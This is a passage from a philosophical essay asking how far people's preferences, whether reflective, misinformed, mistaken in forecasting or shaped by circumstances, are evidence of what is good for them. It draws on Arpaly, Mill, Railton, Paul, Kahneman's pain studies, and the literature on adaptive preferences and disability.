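So far the considered judgment has seemed at least as trustworthy as the impulse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner. He thinks it over, decides he must turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, he can't bring himself to tell them and says it is a white man. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames it on weakness.

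Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck did the right thing for the right reasons, although he didn't recognise them as reasons. While they travel together, Jim tells Huck about his hopes and fears, and Huck comes to see him as a person much like himself. This makes Jim hard to betray. Huck's reluctance depended on the same facts about Jim that made betrayal wrong. If he had kept quiet because he was frightened of the two men, he would have done the right thing by luck.

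Huck would have reached the same considered judgment about anyone who had escaped from slavery, because he was applying a rule his town had taught him. His judgment is therefore evidence of what the town believed, and adds nothing for someone who already knows that. His reluctance to turn Jim in is better evidence, even though his judgment goes against it.

Huck's choice concerns what is right, but Arpaly has a similar example about a person's own good. Emily has always believed she should do a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and sad, and eventually she leaves, thinking she is being foolish. In fact the doctorate is wrong for her, and her feelings are a response to that. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally than she realises.

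These cases show that an unreflective response *can* be the better guide, but not how often it is. We already know that Jim should go free, and Arpaly stipulates that the course is wrong for Emily. Emily doesn't know this when she leaves, and as far as she can tell, her restlessness could just as well be the tiredness many students feel in their first winter and get over by spring.

### When thinking helps

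Thinking makes a preference more reliable when it brings in something relevant that the quick response left out. Beth can taste the ice cream today, but she has to think to take into account its effect on her health in ten years. A delay can help even without further thought, because it allows time for a temporary state such as hunger to pass. The Amsterdam employees who chose in the late afternoon which snack to have after lunch on a later day would probably have chosen better for themselves if they had waited until they had eaten.

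Thinking may add little when a person has often tried the alternatives and quickly found out how each turned out. This would be true of Carla if she had really compared the brands. Thinking can also do harm if the person judges by whatever reasons are easiest to put into words, as the students with the posters seem to have done, or carefully applies a bad standard, as Huck did. It won't help Dan unless he happens to think of the other way to describe the fat content.

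A preference that someone reaches after thinking is not necessarily better evidence than her earlier one, because it also matters what changed her mind. If Amir puts the ice cream back because he remembers that he is lactose intolerant, his second preference is clearly the one to trust. If he puts it back because he imagines what a colleague would say about it, he may know no more about what is good for him than when he picked it up.

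If a quick response and a considered judgment agree but came from different sources, together they support the option more strongly than either does alone. When they disagree, an observer has to ask what each was responding to. If Emily was miserable in the laboratory week after week, whether her experiments worked or not, her feelings are probably a better guide than her belief that she ought to be a chemist. If she wanted to leave only on the day an experiment failed, she should probably wait before she decides.

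## Misinformed preferences and mistaken forecasts

Emily could decide more easily if she knew whether her restlessness would pass by spring. Many preferences are poor evidence of what is better because the person lacks a fact like this or believes something false, and thinking harder won't supply what they don't know.

Suppose a man at a party prefers a glass of gin to a glass of wine, not knowing that one of them is poisoned. If the poisoner picked a glass at random, the man's preference gives a bystander no evidence about which glass is safe. If the poisoner knows his tastes and has an 80 per cent chance of poisoning the drink he will prefer, then his preference for the gin lowers the probability that the gin is safe from 50 to 20 per cent.

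His preference is still good evidence that he would enjoy the gin he thinks he is getting. A host who learns about the poison can act on that evidence by taking away the glass and pouring him gin from a clean bottle. A false belief also doesn't weaken this evidence if the person would have the same preference without it. For example, the man may think the gin is Scottish when it is English, but not care where it was made.

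Hausman excludes the preference for the poisoned glass by requiring that people have true beliefs about their options. Defenders of the constitutive claim exclude it by counting only corrected preferences, and they have proposed several ways to correct them.

### From competent judges to ideal advisers

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that we can tell which of two pleasures is more valuable by finding the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He says that a fool who disagrees with Socrates does so because he knows only his own side of the question. When people who know both pleasures disagree, Mill follows the majority.

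People who know both poetry and drink often choose drink. Mill replies that some of them give in to temptation, while others have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure through lack of use, and so no longer know both. This is probably true of some drinkers. But if Mill disqualifies a judge *because* she prefers drink, the remaining judges' agreement is no evidence that poetry is better. He needs other evidence that she has lost the capacity, for example that she can no longer follow a poem.

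Richard Brandt proposed a more active correction in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. He called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. Someone who avoids all dogs because one bit her as a child might picture the many friendly dogs she has met until her aversion fades. Brandt wanted the process to be free of value judgments, so nobody may praise or scold her during it.

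Allan Gibbard objected in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid attention can produce reactions unrelated to an option's merits. If a person pictured her friends' digestive systems in enough detail, she might no longer want to have dinner with them, and the therapy would have removed a good preference.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences. True preferences are those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in Fumagalli). A widow who wants to sell her house the week after her husband's funeral may fail this last condition even if she has all her facts right. Harsanyi's definition does not explain how to work out what a person's true preferences are.

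Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) treats the corrected self as an adviser. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels wretched and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, Lonnie could use a medical encyclopaedia that Lonnie-Plus doesn't need.

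Railton also thinks that trial and error tends to bring people's wants into line with their interests, which supports the evidential claim. If the shop has no milk and Lonnie happens to buy a clear drink, he will feel better and may want the same drink next time. If Railton is right, we should expect people's preferences to be better evidence about shoes than about pensions, because people find out sooner whether shoes suit them.

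### Whether one adviser could know every life

A person choosing between careers or countries is choosing between whole lives, and an adviser would have to know what each life is like for the person living it. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could know this about all of them. Suppose the adviser learns by living each life in turn, and one is the life of an Amish woman who doesn't know what the outside world offers. An adviser who has already lived as a concert pianist can't experience her life as she does, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of what it is like.

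Suppose instead that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that we should trust her. Someone who suddenly remembers hundreds of incompatible lives might be too bewildered to compare them, and it is hard to say what would count as comparing them well.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati adds that how a life seems depends on the character of the person living it. Years of solitary research feel different to a shy person than to a sociable one. An adviser who could appreciate both experiences would need incompatible traits. And if the adviser doesn't share Leila's character, it is unclear why Leila should care what the adviser wants.

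These are serious objections to the view that a life is better *because* a fully informed adviser would prefer it. If there could be no such adviser, her preferences can't make anything better. The objections are weaker against the claim that preferences are evidence of what is better. Lonnie's doctor can give him good advice without having lived any life but his own, since he only needs to know more than Lonnie about dehydration. Someone curious about Amish life can ask one woman who stayed and another who left, without finding a single person who knows both lives from the inside. But she still has to weigh what they tell her, and for the largest choices that may be as hard as the adviser's task.

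### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them, which is too late to inform a preference about whether to have them. A person who has never eaten durian can't know how it tastes from a description. Other experiences also change what a person cares about, and having a first child often does both. Paul compares the decision to have a child to an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but that no human could understand what it is like.

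Suppose Nadia is wondering whether to have a child. On Paul's view, she can't compare life with a child and life without one by imagining them, because she can't imagine what loving this child would be like. She may also value free weekends now and stop caring about them once the child is born, so her present and later preferences could conflict.

Elizabeth Harman warns against trusting later preferences like Nadia's, even though Nadia will know more by then, in *'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). A mother may reasonably be glad that she had her child even if waiting a few years would have been better, because she loves this child and waiting would have meant having a different one. If parents come to prefer parenthood whether or not it was the better life for them, their preference has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same is true of people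 without children if they would have come to prefer whichever life they led.

Nadia could look instead at how happy parents and non-parents are on average. Paul thinks that someone who let such figures replace her own view of her future would be choosing inauthentically. An observer can still consider the figures, but they may not apply to a nurse who works nights. Paul suggests that Nadia ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. Wanting to find out may be a good reason to have a child, but it is not evidence that she will be better off.

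### Reconstructing an informed preference

An observer who wants to go by someone's informed preference usually has to estimate it, and her estimate may be wrong.

Suppose informed preferences favour the better of two options 90 per cent of the time, while actual preferences do so 75 per cent of the time. An economist who estimates informed preferences correctly 75 per cent of the time will favour the better option only 70 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), assuming her errors don't depend on which option is better. She would do better to rely on people's actual preferences. Her estimates are better evidence than actual preferences only if they are correct more than about 81 per cent of the time.

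The economist can easily tell what an informed person would prefer in the case of the poisoned gin, because almost anyone who learned of the poison would put down the glass. She would find it much harder to tell how a smoker who fully understood the risks would weigh them against the pleasure. If she assumes that health matters more than pleasure and concludes that he would prefer to stop, she has made a standard-first judgment using her own standard. She therefore can't cite his informed preference as evidence that stopping is better for him.

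One way to avoid this is to give people the information and see what they choose. Another is Mill's method of asking people who have had both experiences which they prefer. Psychologists have tested how well such people judge.

### More pain preferred to less

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand came first. Throughout both trials, the students adjusted a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

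After 60 seconds their discomfort averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 on average, but the experience was still distinctly unpleasant. So the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus 30 seconds of milder pain. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication without the dial.

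These students were competent judges by Mill's test, since they had felt both pains within the hour. Yet if an observer knew only that a student preferred his second trial, she should put the probability that it was the less painful one at about 31 per cent. She shouldn't apply this figure to other pairs of experiences, because the researchers designed this pair to mislead.

Their explanation is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The results fit this well. Discomfort fell clearly for 21 of the students, and 17 of them chose the long trial. It fell little or not at all for the other 11, who split almost evenly. The students' choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall, but only at 0.16 with which they thought was shorter. Most students knew which trial had lasted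 longer.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would justify the extra pain. On average, the students rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, which was false. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after the first minute would have chosen to keep their hand in the water. They didn't test this, but they are probably right.

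The case also shows that Mill's and Harsanyi's ways of correcting a preference can conflict. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add some milder pain to the end of a procedure solely to give patients a better memory of it. Patients who heard this described in advance would probably refuse, but patients who had gone through both versions would probably ask for the longer one. The researchers don't claim to know whether the preference based on an accurate description or the one based on experience should count.

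### What the colonoscopy studies measured

The colonoscopy study that Redelmeier and Kahneman published in 1996 examined how much pain patients remembered, although Hersch describes it as a study of their preferences. Patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and rated the total afterwards. Those later ratings correlated strongly with the worst and final pain, and weakly with the procedure's duration. Nobody compared a longer colonoscopy with a shorter one, so the study doesn't show that patients prefer the one with more total pain.

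The researchers did ask about preferences but accidentally left the answers out of their published report. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) give the missing results in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*. About a month after the procedure, 89 patients said whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray if they needed a test in future. Their answers had a correlation of 0.01 with how long their colonoscopy had lasted. The worst and final pain were only slightly better predictors, explaining less than 4 per cent of the variation in their choices.

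Kahneman, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein wrote together because they disagreed about how to interpret such results. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that patients who ignore duration may not be making a mistake. Four experts told them that the length of a patient's last colonoscopy is a poor predictor of the length of the next. If so, a patient deciding whether to have another has no reason to consider how long the last one took. They also point out that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which can distort the sense of time. Kahneman answers that patients who had to report their pain every minute could hardly lose track of time completely, and that the few who had no drugs showed no effect of duration either.

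Ariely, Loewenstein and Kahneman agree that people consider duration when they can see it, for example when choosing between five days in first class on a cruise ship and two weeks in tourist class. Ariely and Loewenstein think that neglecting duration in memory seldom leads people to choose badly. They note that someone deciding which way to drive home knows very well how long each route takes. Kahneman thinks it often does lead to bad choices, because people usually have one experience at a time and later repeat whatever they remember liking.

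Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to change patients' memories. For a randomly chosen half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

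Total pain was about the same in both groups, so the trial doesn't show that patients preferred more pain. Procedures in the extended group lasted less than a minute longer on average, and the average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other. The trial also suggests that memory is less crude than the cold-water experiment implies. Patients' ratings correlated more closely with their average pain throughout the procedure (0.56) than with their pain at its worst moment (0.44) or in its last three minutes (0.33). The ratings were poor only at reflecting how long the procedure lasted.

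Over about the next five years, 53 per cent of the extended group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for medical history and findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent.

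If the effect is real, a preference based on an inaccurate memory may still be for the better option. A patient might return for a repeat colonoscopy, which can catch cancer early, because she remembers the first as less painful than it was. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should therefore prolong a patient's pain to reduce it at the end. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma, though they may upset some of our assumptions about pain.

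### Predicting how things will feel

For most important choices, people have no memory of the options and have to predict how each will feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked university lecturers how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused a permanent post. The lecturers expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years. But former colleagues whom the university had turned down were about as happy as those it had kept on.

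Psychologists concluded from many such studies that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of this apparent error comes from how the questions are worded. Someone asked to predict how she will feel "in general" after an election tends to answer how she will feel about the election. When researchers later ask how she feels in general, she is thinking about other things. Levine and colleagues found that people who predicted and later reported their feelings about the event itself were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people also overestimate when the question is clear, and the two groups have not resolved the disagreement.

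Exaggerated forecasts of happiness distort preferences mainly when people exaggerate some options more than others. If a lecturer expects a permanent post to raise her happiness by four points and a move to the coast to raise it by two, and both have half the effect she expects, her ranking is still right. It may be wrong if she exaggerates only the post. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, describes one way this can happen. People thinking about a new circumstance give it too much weight, and judge what living with it will be like by how the change feels at first. He concludes that it is risky to infer people's experience from their preferences.

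In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked instead whether people prefer what they *expect* to make them happier. They gave several groups of Americans pairs of imaginary options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and time for only six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched about five times in six. When they differed, it was often because people expected the option they chose to bring more purpose, control over their lives, social status or happiness for their families.

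These choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same researchers published a study of real ones. They surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings weighted features such as prestige differently than their forecasts of their own happiness did. Forecasting errors cannot explain this difference, because the researchers compared each student's choices with her own predictions.

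### Letting a coin decide

Steven Levitt found a way to compare how people fared after different choices. He set up a website where people undecided about a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times over a year. Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. Many ignored the coin, but people who got heads were more likely to make the change.

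Levitt used coin tosses to study whether people facing important decisions end up happier if they make a change. Comparing those who changed with those who didn't could mislead, because people with good prospects elsewhere may be both more likely to leave and happier later. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's prospects. People who got heads, which meant change, were happier six months later than people who got tails, which meant staying. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

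The participants had chosen to visit the website, many never answered the later surveys, and some may have persuaded themselves that they liked what they had done. The result also applies only to people undecided enough for a coin to sway them, not to a woman who clearly prefers to keep her job. But if undecided people do tend to be too inclined to stay, an observer should treat their decision to leave as stronger evidence than a decision to stay, because it goes against that bias.

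### When a mismatch is a mistake

These studies show that people prefer the wrong things only if momentary feeling is the measure of welfare. Kahneman defended such a measure, which he called "objective happiness", the sum of a person's pleasures and pains from moment to moment. Hausman criticises it in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* and argues that economists would do better to keep measuring welfare by preferences. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of a climb and still think it was the best week of her year. Ratings of her feelings during the climb would count against that judgement, but she could say that they leave out the summit and the thirty years she will spend remembering it.

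Robert Nozick's best-known argument against the view that welfare is just how one feels relies on preferences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. But in 2010 Felipe De Brigard gave people a scenario in which they were already in such a machine, and about half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the lives they have, so their reluctance is weaker evidence that reality matters for its own sake.

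One can call the students in the cold-water experiment mistaken without assuming that only feelings matter. A student could sensibly accept 30 more seconds of pain for the sake of a better memory, but these students instead said that the long trial had hurt less. On any theory of welfare, a preference based on this false belief is poor evidence. The argument has one gap, since the students compared the trials only after choosing and may have adjusted their descriptions to fit their choice.

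To test whether the students' choices were mistakes by their own standards, a researcher could show each student his own dial readings and let him choose again. After comparing the two durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. If most of the others switched to the short trial, that would be good evidence that they had made a mistake.

The medical students would probably respond differently. Someone who ranked a famous hospital first, while predicting that she would be happier at another, already knows about the mismatch and accepts it. She could still be wrong about how much prestige is worth to her, but information about how she will feel can't show this unless feeling is all that matters. Finding out why she wants the prestige would be more useful, since she may have good reasons or may want it only because everyone around her has always admired it.

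## Preferences shaped by circumstances or by other people

Suppose a medical student wants prestige because everyone around her admires it. Even if she has her facts right and has thought about it for years, it is unclear whether her desire is evidence that prestige is good for her, since she would probably have come to want it whether or not it was. People have the same doubt about preferences shaped by poverty, a strict upbringing or a clever advertisement.

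### The fox and the grapes

*Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), by the social theorist Jon Elster, starts from a fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine. A hungry fox finds that he can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has changed or formed in this way to fit what the person can get.

Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he thought he couldn't have them. If a farmer then fences off the vine, the fox apparently loses nothing by the utilitarian standard, but the farmer can hardly cite the fox's preference to justify the fence. Correcting the fox's beliefs might not restore his desire for the grapes, because he could have lost it without believing anything false about them.

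Elster contrasts the fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, with someone who knows his options are limited and deliberately cultivates wants he can satisfy. Elster calls this second process character planning and thinks it is good for a person's autonomy, whereas adaptation like the fox's happens "behind the back" of the person. People who adapt also tend to lower their opinion of what they can't have, often more than they need to, while planners usually raise their opinion of what they can have.

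*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's book and argues that each fails. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way most people come to want food or sleep. The third is that planners shape their desires according to preferences about what to desire. Against this, Colburn uses Marilyn Friedman's example of an oppressed wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. He proposes instead that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains her preference. The fox, for example, could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he realised he did so only because they were too high.

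This may be the right account of what adaptation does to autonomy, but an observer who wants evidence about fruit should treat the fox and the planner alike. A planner who trains himself to prefer blackberries because he can reach them would have done so however good the grapes were. Unlike the fox, he knows this, so he won't mistake his new preference for a discovery about grapes.

### Contentment among deprived people

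The economist Amartya Sen described beggars, dominated housewives and the long-term unemployed who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they have to go on living. He also cited a survey carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were healthier.

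In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to discuss them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She accepts that her list of central human capabilities goes against what many women have wanted for themselves.

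As an argument about evidence, the reasoning goes like this.

1. If a woman's situation were good for her, she would probably prefer it to the alternatives.
2. If it were bad for her, she would have adapted to it, and would probably prefer it all the same.
3. So her preference is about as probable either way, and says little about how good her situation is.

Suppose that a villager accepts her situation with probability 0.95 if it is good for her and 0.8 if it is bad. Her acceptance is then about 1.2 times as probable if her situation is good, so an observer who starts with even odds should raise the probability that it is good only to 54 per cent. A complaint would be far more informative because it is four times as probable if her situation is bad (0.2 against 0.05). It should lead the same observer to raise the probability that her situation is bad to 80 per cent.

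The argument removes one reason for thinking her situation is good, but it doesn't show that the situation is bad. The case against drinking dirty water needs other evidence, such as what doctors know about cholera.

### Whether people adapt to anything

The second premise is the doubtful one, partly because some of these people may not have changed their preferences at all. Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that Sen's beggar, unlike the fox, doesn't seem to be fooling himself. Many deprived people know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. A beggar like this would take a house if someone offered him one, so an observer who asks only how content he is will misjudge what he prefers.

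Choices can mislead in a similar way. A woman may choose genital cutting because she can't marry without it and can't support herself unless she marries. If she has reasoned well, her choice is good evidence that cutting is her best available option, but no evidence that it is better than a life in which she could do without it. Begon therefore thinks that what people say they would prefer in different circumstances can be a reliable guide even when their choices and apparent satisfaction are not.

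People do not adapt completely to their circumstances. In 2001 Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener reported interviews with 83 poor people in Calcutta, including sex workers and people living on the pavement. On average they were fairly satisfied with particular parts of their lives but slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole. Easterlin observed that richer people within a country tend to report greater happiness, which would also be hard to explain if people became content with whatever they had.

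Still, a study by Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) seems to show the same pattern as the fable. It followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Some patients expected surgeons to reverse it later, and others knew it was permanent. Over six months, the patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, but those with temporary ones did not. If we judged by satisfaction alone, we would conclude that a permanent colostomy is better than a temporary one.

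Elster would say that only the permanent patients had to stop wanting their old lives back. But they also had more reason to find out which foods and clothes suited them and to return to work, while the others may have been waiting for their lives to resume. If so, the permanent patients became more satisfied partly because their lives really improved. This kind of adaptation is learning, and it gives people knowledge that outsiders lack.

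### What disabled people say about their lives

Many people without disabilities think becoming disabled would be one of the worst things that could happen to them, but disabled people often disagree. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. According to Begon, growing evidence suggests that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher.

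The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes relies on such testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that a physical disability may be good, bad or indifferent for a person, depending on what it is combined with. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, she explains that her view allows that disability may always involve some harm, even in a much more inclusive society. She denies only that disability by itself makes a life worse overall.

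Her critics say that disabled people have merely adapted. She replies, in part, that on the account she takes from Sen and Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive only if limited options caused it and it is for something suboptimal. Whether disability is suboptimal is what she and her critics disagree about. She also thinks that people who dismiss this testimony commit testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice.

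She also replies that the same reasoning would discredit gay people who say they are happy being gay. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, answers that a sceptic about disability needn't extend this reasoning to gay people, because the sceptic doesn't think being gay is bad. This seems too quick, because if people become content whatever their situation, a gay man's contentment is as uninformative as a deaf woman's. The sceptic then needs some other reason to think that being gay isn't bad for people, but much of the evidence most of us have is what gay people say about their lives.

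Marsh is more convincing about comparisons. Anita, who has always been deaf, knows whether she likes being deaf. But she can't know from experience how she would have fared as a hearing person, just as a hearing man can't know from experience how he would have fared if he had been born deaf. Someone who lost her hearing as an adult is better able to compare the two, although the change itself may have been painful in ways that deafness is not.

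Disabled people's testimony is also mixed. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who writes that his disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all stigma disappeared, and Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break easily and who says she hates her disability but not her life. Even if only 5 or 10 per cent of disabled people feel this way, they could lower the group's average welfare.

In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Yet, as Marsh notes, 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and few said they were as happy as before. Bruno and colleagues found their respondents through a patients' association, and barely half of those they contacted replied, so the survey may overstate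 how many people with the syndrome are happy.

In 2007 Richard Lucas made a better comparison of life before and after disability, using two long-running national surveys, from Germany and Britain, that had asked the same people about their satisfaction year after year. In the German survey, 679 people became disabled, and he had their ratings for an average of about seven years before the disability and seven years after. Across the two surveys, disability was associated with a drop in satisfaction of between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and people recovered little of it over time. A rating picked at random from before the disability would be higher than one from afterwards about 61 to 82 per cent of the time.

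This counts against the view that becoming disabled doesn't affect people's satisfaction. Barnes could reply that some of the drop probably came from lost income and inaccessible buildings, and that the figures leave out people born disabled. But Lucas's results also count against the claim that people adapt to anything. His respondents' ratings fell and stayed low, so when disabled people do rate their lives highly, their ratings are real evidence.

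Marsh adds that sceptics should apply the same doubts to non-disabled people, who have the same psychology as everyone else and are not clearly much happier than people were a century ago, despite living longer and being far richer. If adaptation is a reason to discount a deaf woman's satisfaction with her life, it is also a reason to discount a hearing man's. His dread of deafness may be no better as evidence, since he has never been deaf and people tend to exaggerate how much a new circumstance would matter.

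### Finding the fault without knowing what is better

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that we have to start from a view about what is good for people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and if we would expect the person to give it up in better conditions. She rejects accounts like Elster's because they cast doubt on preferences that nobody needs to question. For instance, a girl may never have thought about why she doesn't want genital cutting, but no aid worker should try to talk her out of that preference.

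Khader's account makes sense for aid workers deciding which preferences to discuss with people. But it can't help them find out what is bad for people, because they have to know that before they can apply the account. If a worker calls a woman's acceptance of hunger adaptive because hunger is incompatible with flourishing, the worker can't then use that label as evidence that hunger is bad. The last of Khader's conditions is more useful as evidence, because it gives workers a prediction to test. If the woman has plenty to eat for a year and still prefers her old diet, the worker should wonder whether her own judgment of the preference was wrong.

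Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. This seems right as a point about evidence. A boy who grows up on an island comes to love sailing, though in the mountains he would have loved skiing. His preference has adapted to what was available. But he would have given up sailing if it had bored or frightened him, so his love of it is still evidence that it is good for him. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (Eftekhari 2021) replies that adaptive preferences are problematic because they are irrational. But an irrational preference can still be good evidence of what is better. Huckleberry Finn thought his loyalty to Jim was foolish, yet it was a better guide than his principles.

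The same point applies to the common complaint that someone likes a thing only because she grew up with it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He found it disturbing that he would probably have believed the opposite if he had gone to Harvard. But such a fact doesn't show that an upbringing is unreliable. Someone who grew up far from water might never have learned to enjoy swimming, but that gives a swimmer no reason to doubt that swimming is good for her. The critic also has to show that the upbringing would have produced the preference even if its object had been worthless, which is what Street claims about natural selection.

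Researchers can sometimes show that circumstances have shaped a preference without deciding which option is better. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each of them a swap. He found that 89 per cent of the students with mugs kept them, and 90 per cent of those with chocolate kept it. When a third group could choose freely between the two, 56 per cent took the mug. The groups presumably had similar tastes to begin with, so most students must have preferred what they had because they had it. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found that the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter hands out the goods and offers the swap, so these percentages may not be typical.

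Preferences about whole lives raise a further difficulty, because people can grow into the life they have. A deaf woman who has spent thirty years among friends who sign might be worse off if she gained hearing, and a hearing man might be worse off if he lost it. Each would then be right to prefer their own life, even though their preferences follow their circumstances as closely as the students' did. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo 2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and good from the perspective of another. For example, a girl might be worse off for learning to want only a domestic life, but by fifty she may have built a life in which that preference serves her well.

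### Advertising and indoctrination

Other people can shape a preference as effectively as poverty can. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2010) worked with a South African lender that sent former customers letters with randomly varied interest rates and designs. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand for loans about as much as cutting the interest rate by 25 percent. The lender could have used the same photograph whether or not a loan suited the customer, so the applications it prompted were not evidence that borrowing was good for those people. Applications prompted by a lower rate were better evidence, since the rate affects how good the loan is.

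Some advertisements contain facts, such as how little water a washing machine uses. Once we know those facts, a preference based on them alone gives us no further evidence of what is better, as with the surveyor's report. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even an advertisement without facts can be a sign of quality, because a firm gains more from attracting customers if they like the product enough to buy it again. This is plausible for products people buy often, such as soap, but much less so for those they usually buy only once, such as funeral plans.

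When someone else has instilled a preference, its strength as evidence depends on how that person chose what to instil. Suppose a mother hides the biscuits and makes a show of loving broccoli until her son prefers it. She has manipulated him, but she wouldn't have done it with something harmful, so his preference is good evidence that broccoli is good for him. A cult leader gains from teaching his followers to want to give him their savings, whether or not giving is good for them. If he picks people who can't afford it, their wanting to give is evidence that giving is bad for them.

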